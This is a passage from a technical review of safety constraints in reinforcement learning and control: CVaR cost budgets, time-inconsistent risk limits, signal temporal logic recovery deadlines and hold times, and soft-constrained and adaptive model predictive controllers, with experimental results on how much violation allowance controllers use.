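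A variant of OQ-SAC that penalized average predicted cost was just as safe on the two runners where it was tested, and it earned more reward on one of them under equal training, so the tail-aware penalty was not the reason OQ-SAC was safe. SAC-Lag also met the tail limit on those two runners when trained with a limit of 5 or 10 instead of 25, though in only one run each. OQ-SAC's runners kept the tail within the limit by hardly ever speeding. Their mean costs were between 0 and 2.4, so they left almost the whole allowance unused.

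Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its worst cases when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Every half-cheetah episode they examined was within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1 only 7 per cent of episodes were within budget, and on PointGoal2 the safe episodes earned almost no reward.

Part of this explanation nearly restates the result, since the worst-decile cost can be within budget only if at least 90 per cent of episodes are. The new information is that safe episodes in the running tasks also earned high rewards. But all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures were in navigation tasks, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

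To separate the two, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the worst-decile cost rose from 40.9 to 82.3 and then 176.9. With sixteen, return fell to 6.8 and the cost reached 397.2. The two-hazard run broke the pattern: it had almost no return and a cost of 116.2, even though 94 per cent of its episodes were safe. The experiment held the penalty on cost fixed, so we can infer little from it about what an agent would do if the penalty rose until the agent met the limit.

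### Limiting the excess over the budget

Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit a simpler quantity, the expected excess over a budget *b*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-b,\,0)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Costs below *b* don't count at all, and each unit above it counts in proportion to its probability. In their formal problem ε is zero, which forbids any overspending, but training uses a small positive tolerance. Setting ν = *b* in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows what such a tolerance guarantees:

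$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le b+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

With a budget of 25, an expected excess of 0.5 keeps the worst-decile cost at or below 30.

Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), gives the agent its accumulated cost as an input. A quantile critic predicts the distribution of the cost still to come, and the method penalizes the agent for the average amount by which the total would exceed the budget. It raises the penalty when sampled episodes exceed the budget by more than the tolerance. It also varies the starting budget during training, so one policy can work with several budgets.

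They compared UCP with a risk-neutral version that differs only in limiting average cost. The task, CarGoal1, has a car driving to goals among hazards, with a budget of 25. They also trained both versions with a single fixed budget:

| Limit on | Budget in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost when over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Varied | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
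| Expected excess | Varied | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Expected excess | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The risk-neutral agent with varied budgets is the skilled agent that the navigation results above lacked. It earns a high return and its average spending is almost exactly at its limit, but it overspends in more than a third of episodes. Limiting the excess cut the expected overspend from about 7.6 units per episode to 0.6 and reduced return by 2 per cent. With a fixed budget, limiting the excess almost eliminated overspending but reduced return by 18 per cent.

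UCP's figures imply a worst-decile cost of about 31, still slightly over a limit of 25, while the risk-neutral agent's must be at least 46. Both are far below the 110 or more that Tetteh and Fleming measured for agents on PointGoal1. The robots differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that weak training explains a good part of those agents' failures and that navigating among hazards does not by itself make the worst cases uncontrollable.

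### More risk after a clean start

A CVaR limit applies to the risk of a whole episode, as assessed at the start. Partway through, when the agent knows more, the limit may allow risks that it would forbid if someone reapplied it at that point.

Suppose a car's trip has two parts. In the first, traffic forces the car out of its lane on half of all trips, at a cost of 10. In the second, the car can take a shortcut that saves time but has a 4 per cent chance of a cost of 80. The average cost of the worst 10 per cent of trips may be at most 25, and the car may not decide at random whether to take the shortcut.

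| When the car takes the shortcut | CVaR seen from the start |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 |
| Only after a clean first half | 24 |
| Only after a costly first half | 26 |
| Always | 40 |

The best rule within the limit is to take the shortcut only after a clean first half. Under that rule, 2 per cent of all trips cost 80, and the other 8 per cent in the worst decile cost 10. If the car recomputes the limit halfway through each trip, it never takes the shortcut, because the shortcut's CVaR is then 32 after a clean first half and 42 after a costly one, both over the limit. A car that follows the original limit takes the shortcut on half its trips. It meets that limit over all trips, but an auditor who looked only at trips with a clean first half would measure an average cost of 32 in the worst decile.

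Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, use this freedom deliberately. Once a run can no longer end among the worst cases, their planner switches to the policy that is best on average, provided that the total cost can't exceed the Value at Risk. They tested it in a ten-round betting game. A standard planner stops betting when a jackpot has made it safe, but theirs keeps betting aggressively. The worst fifth of games ended with about 8 units of money under both planners, while the average across all games rose from 17 to 24. The extra risk doesn't worsen the CVaR, which excludes everything below the threshold.

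Good luck can also make an agent more cautious. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) simulates agents that have to pass a lava pit. The agent that keeps to its original CVaR takes a riskier route at first and stays further from the pit later. Gagne and Dayan explain the shift with a simpler problem, in which an agent has a 5 per cent chance of dying at each step and cares about the worst 30 per cent of runs. Deaths at the first step fill 5 of those 30 percentage points. The other 25 lie among the 95 per cent of runs that survive, so a survivor should attend to the worst 26 per cent of its own futures, and after another step to the worst 22 per cent. The survivor becomes more cautious because it still faces the same risk of death at the next step, and those deaths now make up a larger share of the outcomes it considers.

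Recomputing the limit can also make the agent abandon plans that it was right to make. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with rewards and α = 0.1. An agent has a 90 per cent chance of receiving 2. Otherwise it must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Viewed from the start, this choice makes up the whole of the worst tenth of outcomes, so the agent values the gamble at its average of 0.7 and plans to take it. An agent that recomputes when it reaches the choice considers only the worst tenth of the gamble, which is −2, and takes the certain 0. Viewed from the start, its worst tenth of outcomes then averages 0 instead of the planned 0.7.

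This is time inconsistency. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, define time consistency as follows. If two plans have the same outcomes up to some later time, and a risk measure would rank one as less risky from then on whatever has happened, it must also rank that plan as less risky now. They cite a proof that, under weak conditions, only nested measures have this property. A nested CVaR averages the worst cases at the last step, treats that average as the outcome, and repeats the calculation one step earlier.

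Nesting can make a plan look far more dangerous than it is. Gagne and Dayan consider four steps that each pay 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Measured from the start with α = 0.1, the worst tenth of total payoffs averages about +0.9. Nested CVaR counts a loss at every step and gives −4, a total that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) likewise describes such measures as potentially much more conservative, and harder to interpret. A designer therefore has to choose between a limit that is easy to interpret over all episodes and one that won't give the agent a reason to change its plan halfway through.

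### Estimating a tail from few episodes

A policy that costs 250 in one episode out of a hundred, and nothing otherwise, has a true worst-decile cost of 25. A test of 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no costly episode, which gives an estimate of 0, and another 37 per cent chance of containing exactly one, which gives the right answer. Otherwise the estimate is 50 or more. If the policy instead costs 2,500 once in a thousand episodes, the test contains no costly episode nine times in ten.

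Estimates of the average of the worst cases improve slowly as the sample grows. Rigter and colleagues planned car routes across Los Angeles and evaluated each policy on 20,000 simulated trips. For one planner, the standard error was 0.11 minutes for the average journey time but 1.36 minutes for the average of the worst 2 per cent. Estimating the second average as precisely as the first would take about 150 times as many trips.

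Each tail estimate by Tetteh and Fleming averages only ten episodes. Their finding that the navigation agents failed is still fairly secure, because costs of four or more times the limit, repeated across several runs, are hard to attribute to bad luck. But ten episodes are too few to reliably rank methods with similar tails. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because a rare disaster may not have occurred during the test.

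Small samples are a bigger problem during training. In the runs where the multiplier responded to the tail, the program estimated the tail from the ten most recent episodes, so the "worst 10 per cent" was a single episode. For the policy with a cost of 250 once in a hundred episodes, the estimate would be 0 about 90 per cent of the time and 250 the rest. The program would relax the penalty for long stretches and then raise it sharply, even though the policy had not changed and was exactly at its limit.

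## What can an agent do within a recovery deadline?

A recovery deadline T_rec applies to each violation separately, so we can check it from a recording of a single trip without estimating an average or probability. The car that left its lane for two seconds in every minute met such a deadline each time. A car can even spend nearly a whole trip outside its lane and still meet every deadline.

### Signal temporal logic

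Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on how measured quantities change over time. A signal is a record of those quantities, such as a car's distance *y* in metres from the centre of its lane, measured ten times a second. A predicate compares a quantity with a threshold. If being in the lane means being at most a metre from the centre, the predicate is *y* ≤ 1. The symbol φ stands for any requirement written in STL.

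Larger formulas combine predicates using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and three operators for time: G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Each time operator has an interval, counted from the formula's evaluation time. A robustness score measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates a formula.

| Formula | True if | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| *y* ≤ 1 | The car is within a metre of the centre | 1 − *y* |
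| ¬φ | φ is false | Minus the score of φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Both are true | The lower of the two scores |
| G_[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from *a* to *b* | The lowest score of φ in the interval |
| F_[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from *a* to *b* | The highest score of φ in the interval |
| φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some moment from *a* to *b*, and φ₁ is true at every moment before it | For each possible moment, the lower of φ₂'s score then and φ₁'s lowest score before it; then the highest of these |

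*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) explains that a positive score means the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score means the signal violates it. Suppose four samples of *y* are 0.2, 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9, with margins of 0.8, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. "Always in the lane" scores the lowest margin, −0.3, and "eventually in the lane" scores the highest, 0.8.

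### A deadline without a hold time

The rule "every violation must end within T_rec" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\neg\varphi\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,T_{\text{rec}}]}\,\varphi\big)$$

Whenever the car is outside its lane, it must return within the deadline, but it only has to stay inside for one sample. With ten samples a second and a two-second deadline, a car that leaves its lane at sample 0 must be back by sample 20. It can return for that one sample and leave again at sample 21. It can repeat this cycle forever, so 20 of every 21 samples, or about 95 per cent, may be unsafe.

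Measuring more often makes the rule weaker. At a hundred samples a second, the shortest recovery that counts lasts a hundredth of a second, so the car can be outside for 200 of every 201 samples. A real car couldn't cross the line and return that fast, but this physical limit doesn't protect a rule on a quantity that can change quickly, such as the power a device draws.

### Adding a hold time

Chen and colleagues combine the deadline with the hold time T_hold in one formula:

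$$R(\varphi)=\neg\varphi\;\,\mathbf{U}_{[0,T_{\text{rec}}]}\;\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,T_{\text{hold}})}\,\varphi$$

In words, the violation may continue until a moment, no later than the deadline, from which φ holds without interruption for the hold time. If the formula applies at each violated moment, the worst repeating pattern is a violation of length T_rec followed by compliance of length T_hold. The largest share of time in violation over a long run is therefore

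$$\frac{T_{\text{rec}}}{T_{\text{rec}}+T_{\text{hold}}}$$

| Hold time, with a two-second deadline | Largest share of time in violation |
|---|---|
| One sample (0.1 s) | 95% |
| 2 s | 50% |
| 18 s | 10% |
| 198 s | 1% |

With an 18-second hold time, the car may be outside its lane for 2 seconds in every 20, or six minutes an hour. The share can be higher over a short trip, because the trip may both begin and end with a violation.

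A simpler formula, which control engineers call stability or stabilization, requires only that some lasting recovery begins before the deadline. If it is applied at each moment of violation, it permits the same 10 per cent, but it also allows the car to weave in and out of the lane during the two seconds before it settles. Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't allow this weaving, because it requires the first return to the lane to last.

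### Where the formula applies

The 10 per cent figure depends on applying the formula at violated moments only:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\neg\varphi\rightarrow R(\varphi)\big)$$

Dropping the condition gives G R(φ), which requires R(φ) at every moment. Chen and colleagues allow this form and describe it as enforcing the requirement for each recovery. Taken literally, it is far stricter. If the hold time is longer than one sample, a car that is in its lane may never leave it again. Suppose the car is in its lane at some sample. The part of R(φ) before "until" describes a violation, and no violation is under way, so the hold time has to start immediately. The car must therefore also be in its lane at the next sample, and the same argument applies at every sample after that.

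Chen and colleagues' own examples show the effect. They score a run with two numbers: how long before the deadline the system recovered, and how much longer than the hold time it then stayed compliant. In one example, the deadline is one sample, the hold time is two, and the requirement is that a signal stays positive. At sample 5 the signal is positive but about to turn non-positive. Its score is (1, −1), which counts as a failure even though the signal is compliant at that moment. In another example, a delivery drone never breaks its height limit of 120 metres, yet its worst score is (4, −4). That score comes from the last moment of the recording, when no time remains to show four seconds of compliance.

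Applying the formula only at the start of a trip has the opposite problem. A car that starts in its lane and stays there for 18 seconds satisfies R(φ), whatever it does afterwards.

| Where R(φ) applies | What the car may do, with a 2 s deadline and an 18 s hold time |
|---|---|
| At the start only | Anything, after its first 18 seconds of compliance |
| At every moment | Never leave its lane after first being inside it |
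| At every violated moment | Leave for up to 2 seconds in every 20 |

The middle version bans every new departure, even if the designer meant it to allow for disturbances. If disturbances make some departures unavoidable, no policy can meet the rule, and a training program that penalizes failure will penalize a prompt return as much as a slow one.

### At most *m* violations in any *K* steps

Real-time engineers use another kind of rule, the weakly hard constraint, for tasks that can tolerate an occasional failure, such as a control program that sometimes misses its deadline for computing the next action. It permits at most *m* violations in any *K* consecutive steps. An agent can therefore be in violation for up to *m*/*K* of its steps in the long run, and all *m* violations may be consecutive. If the count instead reset at fixed times, an agent could commit *m* violations just before a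 reset and *m* more just after it.

With *m* = 20 and *K* = 200 at ten samples a second, the car may again be outside its lane 10 per cent of the time. It still can't stay out for more than two seconds at once, because 21 violations in a row would break the rule. But it doesn't have to stay in its lane for 18 seconds after every return, as the hold time requires, so it could be out for one sample in every ten.

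Every record that meets the deadline and hold time also meets the 20-in-200 limit, but not the reverse. Any 200 consecutive samples that contain parts of two departures must also contain the 180 compliant samples between them, which leaves room for at most 20 violations. The hold time suits cases in which each crossing is dangerous in itself. If harm instead adds up sample by sample, a weakly hard constraint is a better fit.

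None of these rules limits how severe a violation can be, because they all depend only on whether φ is true or false. Physical limits restrict severity a little. A car that can move sideways at one metre a second, and has to be back in two seconds, can get at most a metre over the line. A designer who wants a firm limit has to add a separate condition, such as "always *y* ≤ 1.5", and join it to the recovery rule with "and".

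### What the robustness score ignores

Many controllers and learning agents maximize a formula's robustness score instead of only checking whether the formula is true. The score is calculated from minima and maxima, so it usually depends on a single moment. If a gust pushes a car half a metre over the line once, "always in the lane" scores −0.5 for the trip. Any later departure of up to half a metre leaves the score unchanged, so an optimizer that maximizes only the score has no incentive to avoid it.

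When the deadline has no hold time, the less safe car can even get the higher score. A car already in its lane needs no time to recover, so the formula is equivalent to "every two-second stretch contains a safe moment". Each stretch therefore gets the score of its best moment, and the trip gets the score of its worst stretch. Suppose one car stays 0.8 metres from the centre, so it never leaves its lane and scores 0.2. A second car swings from two metres left of the centre to two metres right, passing through the centre every two seconds. It is outside the lane two-thirds of the time, but it scores 1, the highest possible.

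A controller that treats the rule as a constraint and pursues some other reward has different incentives. If it earns reward for each second outside the lane, it gains by staying out until the deadline. If only the first moment outside is useful, for example because it gets the car past an obstacle, the controller gains nothing by staying out longer. Returning may also have a drawback, such as the energy a sharp turn uses. Since a late return satisfies "eventually" as well as an early one, the controller may then delay returning.

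A hold time strengthens the incentive to wait before returning. After every departure, however short, the car must stay in its lane for 18 seconds. It can be outside for 1 second in 19 if each departure lasts one second, and for 2 seconds in 20, nearly twice the share, if each lasts two. A reward-seeking car therefore leaves its lane less often but stays out as long as the rule allows each time. It also has no allowance left for emergencies, so if a van forces it out during the hold time, it breaks the rule.

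### Scoring time instead of distance

Time robustness measures how far a signal could shift in time without changing whether it satisfies the formula. For a predicate, one version measures how long the current truth value will last, and another how long it has already lasted. A controller that maximizes either version has some incentive to comply for longer than the formula requires.

Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, identify two weaknesses in time robustness. It still uses minima and maxima, so one bad miss determines the score regardless of the rest of the signal. It can also fail to distinguish success from failure at the deadline. If a condition must hold at some step from 5 to 10, a signal that meets it only at step 10 and one that first meets it at step 11 both score 0. An optimizer with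 an incentive to wait would delay until this deadline.

Their alternative, temporal relaxation, measures how much the time limits would have to change for the signal to satisfy the formula. For an "eventually" task, it is the number of steps by which the signal misses the interval, divided by the largest miss the user will accept. For an "always" task, it is the number of steps missing at the two ends of the interval, divided by the largest number the user will accept. A score of 0 means no relaxation, and 1 means the controller has given up the task. For tasks joined by "and", the metric averages the scores, so every miss affects the result.

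The test used a simulated robot that couldn't complete three tasks on time. It had to visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in region C from step 47 to step 67, and visit region B between steps 77 and 87.

| What the controller optimized | Visit to A | Stay in C | Visit to B | Temporal relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal relaxation | Step 28 | Steps 53–67 | Step 89 | 0.277 |
| Time robustness, looking forwards | On time | Steps 59–65 | Step 95 | 0.465 |
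| Time robustness, looking backwards | Step 21 | Steps 50–62 | On time | 0.461 |

Only the first controller minimized this metric, so it was bound to score best on it. It did so by missing all three targets slightly, while each of the others fully met one target. Several small misses are better when harm grows steadily with delay, but not when the harm becomes irreversible at the deadline.

A second example shows a greater risk for safety rules. The signal had to stay above 5 from step 15 to step 25 (the "always" task), then fall below −5 during one later interval and rise above 5 again during another. Maximizing time robustness failed all three tasks. Minimizing temporal relaxation dropped the "always" task and completed the other two on time, for a score of 0.33. That is sensible if the three tasks are equally valuable, but if the "always" task is the safety requirement, the controller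 has violated it to finish the other tasks on time.

Temporal relaxation also does not reward finishing early. A controller that minimizes it will finish at the last permitted moment if hurrying carries any penalty.

### Fast recovery against lasting recovery

Chen, Paoletti and colleagues built controllers that optimize both recovery time and later compliance in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). At each step, their program computes the plans for which neither can improve without worsening the other, then picks one using a stated preference. They tested the program on a simulated car that starts outside its lane, with a recovery deadline of 1.8 seconds and a hold time of 2.5 seconds.

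| Preference | Time to recover | Compliance afterwards | Meets the deadline? | Meets the hold time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast recovery | 1.5 s | 0.4 s | Yes | No |
| Whichever is harder to achieve | 1.8 s | 0.6 s | Yes | No |
| Lasting compliance | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | No | Yes |

The fast controller steers hard, overshoots and soon loses the lane again. The steady one returns half a second later and stays in the lane until the six-second test ends. If the only requirement were a deadline, the first controller could pass and the second fail, although most passengers would surely prefer the second. The result also shows that a designer can't choose the two times independently, because the car's dynamics may make a given pair impossible.

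The second test involves two delivery robots that must drop off packages on time and keep their batteries above a minimum level. After a violation, they should meet all the requirements again within 25 time steps and keep meeting them for at least 20. In one plan, the robots recover after 16 steps because one of them skips charging, but this uses up battery charge it needs later and causes another violation 15 steps after the recovery. In another plan, charging comes first, and the robots recover after 29 steps and meet the requirements for 24.

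These controllers had no reward for staying in violation, so the tests measure a trade-off between two kinds of safety, not whether a controller would exploit the rule for reward. Chen and colleagues' drone violated a requirement several times by coming within 1.5 metres of a building as it climbed in a spiral. Its load made it unstable, and it gained nothing from the violations. In the worst case it took 4.25 seconds to recover, just over the four-second deadline, and then kept its distance for 9.8 seconds.

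*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a remote-control problem in which an optimizer has more to gain from violations. A controller must keep a noisy system near a target while minimizing the energy used for control and for receiving measurements by radio, so letting the system drift can save energy. The constraint is Chen and colleagues' formula with a deadline of 20 steps, a hold time of 10 and a failure probability of at most 0.01. If applied at violated moments, it would permit violation two-thirds of the time.

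Bennis and colleagues describe their constraint as a rule for recovering from violations, but they impose it at every step, which, read literally, would forbid most new violations. When the noise increased, their adaptive controller detected the change and remained far more stable than one designed for the original noise level. They don't report how much time the adaptive controller spent in violation, so we can't tell whether it used the allowance to save energy.

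### Agents that learn under temporal rules

A learning agent has to track how long ago it left the lane, whether it is trying to return on time or as late as the deadline allows. If it observes only its position, it can't tell whether it left a moment ago or almost two seconds ago. Training methods for temporal rules often supply the memory it needs. A reward machine, for example, is a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a task and sets rewards based on that progress. *About Time* (2025) extends the idea to timed reward machines, and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with STL in simulated highway driving.

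An agent's incentive to violate the formula also depends on how the formula is used in training. If the robustness score is the whole reward, the agent gains from a violation only through what the score fails to measure, as the weaving car does. If the formula is a constraint on some other reward, the agent may earn more of that reward by using up the deadline. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites earlier work that takes the second approach, enforcing STL constraints with the Lagrangian method used for cost budgets.

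Stricter enforcement doesn't remove this incentive. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) presents a method that enforces STL constraints both during training and in the final policy. But if the formula permits 20 unsafe samples in every 21, the agent can still use all 20 under perfect enforcement. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) bases the reward on a spatiotemporal tube, a region of permitted states that changes over time. A tube that narrowed steadily back to the lane would leave the agent little choice about when to return.

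The pattern of repeated violation with momentary compliance is derived from the formula, and none of the experiments described above shows a trained agent learning it. As with cost budgets, a direct test would vary only the limit. It would reward an agent for time outside its lane, let it observe how long it has been out, and train it with deadlines of one, two and four seconds. If the agent exploits the rule, it should stay out for just under each deadline and return only long enough to satisfy the hold time.

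### Traffic rules with time to recover

Brief violations are a normal part of driving. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no test of compliance can't represent reasonable deviations, such as exceeding the speed limit for a moment to avoid an obstacle. It uses STL robustness to measure the degree of compliance instead. This measure reflects how large a deviation is, but not whether it was reasonable. A driver who exceeds the limit by 10 km/h to avoid an obstacle gets the same score as one who does so to save time, unless the STL formula mentions the obstacle.

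A formalized version of the German safe-distance rule ties recovery time to the cause of the violation. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking driving decisions made by a language model, states the basic rule that the gap to the vehicle in front must exceed a threshold based on both vehicles' speeds and the following car's reaction time. A fuller version for motorways gives the following car a fixed time to restore the gap if another vehicle cuts in and makes it too small.

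The clock starts when another vehicle cuts in, so a car can't obtain the allowance by driving up to the vehicle in front. If the car has three seconds to recover and a vehicle cuts in every 30 seconds, the car is allowed to be too close for 10 per cent of the trip, the same share as under the lane rule with an 18-second hold time. But under a recovery deadline, traffic determines how often the car may use the allowance. The car controls only how much of each three seconds it uses and, unless another rule limits this, how close it stays during that time.

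*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also measures recovery time from an outside event. It proves that if a group of agents meets its specification when the environment changes, both their knowledge and their actions recover within set times and then stay recovered for set times. A rule of this kind must also forbid violations when no disturbance has occurred, because otherwise it does not cover violations that the agent chooses to make.

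Some planners delay corrections on purpose. The planner in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) checks a planned trajectory against traffic rules written in STL. If it finds a violation, it keeps the original plan for as long as it can and changes only what comes after. The repaired trajectory complies with the rules and stays as close as possible to the original. Under a rule that allows three seconds to restore a gap, however, a car following the same principle would start braking at the last moment when it could still restore the gap in time. If the road were more slippery than the planner assumed, the car would miss the deadline.

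## Do engineered controllers spend the violations they are allowed?

Many industrial controllers use model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to plan its actions over a short horizon, such as the next 24 hours of heating. It carries out only the first action, measures the result and plans again. A heating controller might replan every 15 minutes.

Some limits in such a plan can't physically be exceeded, such as how far a valve opens. But a disturbance can push the system past limits on results, such as room temperature. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, explain that if the controller treats such a limit as absolute, there may be no plan that satisfies it. Dropping the limit for part of the horizon gives the controller a plan, but can lead to large violations. Engineers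 therefore often soften the limit, letting the plan exceed it by an amount *v* at a penalty. They call *v* a slack variable, although it measures the violation, not unused allowance.

### The shape of the penalty

A soft constraint has no stated allowance, so the penalty determines how far the controller goes past the limit. Suppose each unit of violation gains 6, perhaps in saved energy. With a quadratic penalty of weight ρ, the net gain is

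$$6v-\rho v^2$$

which is highest at *v* = 3/ρ. A weight of 10 leaves a violation of 0.3 and a weight of 1,000 leaves 0.003, but no weight leaves zero. The square of a very small violation is negligible next to its gain, so the controller always crosses the limit slightly, even when it could comply.

With a linear penalty of weight κ, a violation of size *v* brings a net gain of (6 − κ)*v*. If κ is above 6, the controller complies whenever it can, but if κ is below 6, a larger violation is always better. Engineers call a penalty exact if the controller behaves as it would under a hard limit whenever compliance is feasible. The threshold of 6 is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, and *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) gives the general condition that the weight must exceed this multiplier. The multiplier changes with circumstances. A weight of 7 is enough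 on a mild day, when each unit of violation gains 6, but not on a cold day, when it gains 8.

Designers still use quadratic penalties, partly for computational reasons. Quadratic penalties are smooth and fit directly into fast least-squares solvers, whereas linear penalties need extra variables and inequalities (*Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems*, 2023). Quadratic penalties also favour longer, milder violations when some violation is unavoidable. If a storm forces four units of violation in total, a linear penalty is the same for one step at 4 as for four steps at 1, but a quadratic penalty is four times higher for the single large violation.

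Zeilinger and colleagues combine linear and quadratic penalties, as does *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013). With a linear weight of 7 and a quadratic weight of 10, the controller doesn't violate the limit when each unit of violation improves the rest of the objective by 6, and exceeds it by only 0.05 when each unit improves it by 8.

Some violations can go unpenalized because of how the penalty counts them. The vehicle controller in *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) can use a single slack variable for several limits, which penalizes only the largest violation at each step. Once the vehicle has to exceed one limit, it can exceed the others by up to the same scaled amount at no extra penalty. Many controllers also check limits only at the planned time points, so the system may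 break them in between. *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration* suggests penalizing violations over the whole interval instead.

### Controllers that track their own violations

A penalty weight doesn't set a violation rate, so some controllers use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation at each step of the plan. In *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013) reported that earlier controllers based on sampled scenarios either aimed to avoid all violations or stayed far below the permitted rate. They considered this a defect because more violations, still within the limit, could have improved performance. They proposed applying the limit to the average violation rate over time.

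A controller can reach a target rate more directly by measuring its violations and adjusting its caution. Shi and Jones (2025), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, do this with a running balance *b*:

$$b_t=b_{t-1}+\eta\,(p-z_t)$$

Here *p* is the permitted violation rate, *z* is 1 if the current step violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the balance moves. With *p* at 5 per cent and η at 0.1, each compliant step adds 0.005 and each violation subtracts 0.095, so 19 compliant steps offset one violation.

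The balance determines how large a forecast error the controller guards against. Suppose a room must stay above 21°C, and 80 per cent of past forecast errors were below half a degree. With a balance of 0.2, the controller guards against all but the largest 20 per cent of errors, so it plans for at least 21.5°C. At a balance of 1 or more, it keeps no margin, and at zero it guards against the largest error assumed possible.

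Adding up the updates over *T* steps gives the average violation rate:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_t=p+\frac{b_0-b_T}{\eta T}$$

A bounded balance determines the long-run violation rate, as a bounded multiplier does in Lagrangian training. If the balance never falls below some fixed level, the long-run rate is at most *p*. If it also never rises above some fixed level, the rate converges to *p*, so the controller uses its whole allowance.

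Shi and Jones keep the balance from falling too far by requiring the controller to guarantee compliance at the next step whenever the balance is nearly exhausted. Their proof assumes a linear system whose state the controller can measure, with disturbances inside known bounds. It also assumes a robust invariant set, a region where the controller can always keep the state and ensure compliance at the next step. The controller doesn't need to know how likely each disturbance is. Model errors can count as disturbances if they stay within the bounds. The guarantees held in all 30 trials with inaccurate models.

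Shi and Jones compared their controller with several others in a simulation of 1,000 steps. One earlier controller also guaranteed a violation rate without knowing the probabilities of disturbances. The costs below measure control performance relative to a standard controller that ignores the limits and breaks them in 49 per cent of steps.

| Permitted rate | Rate, new controller | Cost, new controller | Rate, earlier controller | Cost, earlier controller |
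|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.9 | 0% | 12.9 |
| 10% | 10.3% | 2.5 | 9.9% | 9.4 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 1.7 | 19.9% | 5.2 |
| 30% | 29.5% | 1.4 | 29.9% | 3.0 |
| 40% | 39.5% | 1.2 | 39.9% | 1.6 |

Both controllers used almost all of their allowance at every setting, but with a 10 per cent allowance, the earlier controller's cost was nearly four times the later one's.

The new controller's rate of 10.3 per cent is slightly over the limit because this version guarantees only the long-run average. Early in the run, its average reached 25 per cent. A stricter version, which starts with a balance of zero, kept the average below 10 per cent throughout, at a cost of 2.8.

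### A 5 per cent allowance for discomfort

*Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Shi, Salzmann and Jones, 2026) applied this method to buildings. Its main target came from EN 15251, a European standard for indoor environments that permits conditions outside the comfort range 5 per cent of the time.

Robust invariant sets are hard to compute for buildings, so an ordinary thermostat controller takes over as a backup when the balance reaches zero or the temperature leaves a wide operating range. The guarantee requires the backup to keep violations at or below the target rate over any long enough period, which a properly sized heating system can normally do.

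Three of the four test buildings were detailed simulations: a family house in Brussels, a school in Copenhagen and an office floor in Chicago. Each simulation covered the two weeks around the year's peak heating demand, with a minimum of 21°C during occupied hours and 18°C otherwise. Shi and colleagues averaged five runs with different measurement noise. The fourth building was a real lecture hall in Lausanne, in use during the summer of 2024, and its temperature had to stay between 21 and 25°C. Savings are relative to each building's default controller.

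| Building | Time in violation (target 5%) | Energy saved | Severity (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 4.46% | 30.1% | 0.03 |
| School | 4.24% | 11.2% | 0.88 |
| Office floor | 4.82% | 27.1% | 0.65 |
| Lecture hall | 5.00% | 20.5% | 0.48 |

The controllers used between 85 and 100 per cent of the allowance, but most of the energy savings didn't depend on using that much. With a target of 1.25 per cent, the same method still saved 29.0 per cent in the house, 8.9 per cent in the school and 23.0 per cent in the office. The default controllers were conservative, which left plenty of energy to save without extra discomfort. In the lecture hall, for example, the default controller was set to cool to 23°C, although the comfort range went up to 25°C.

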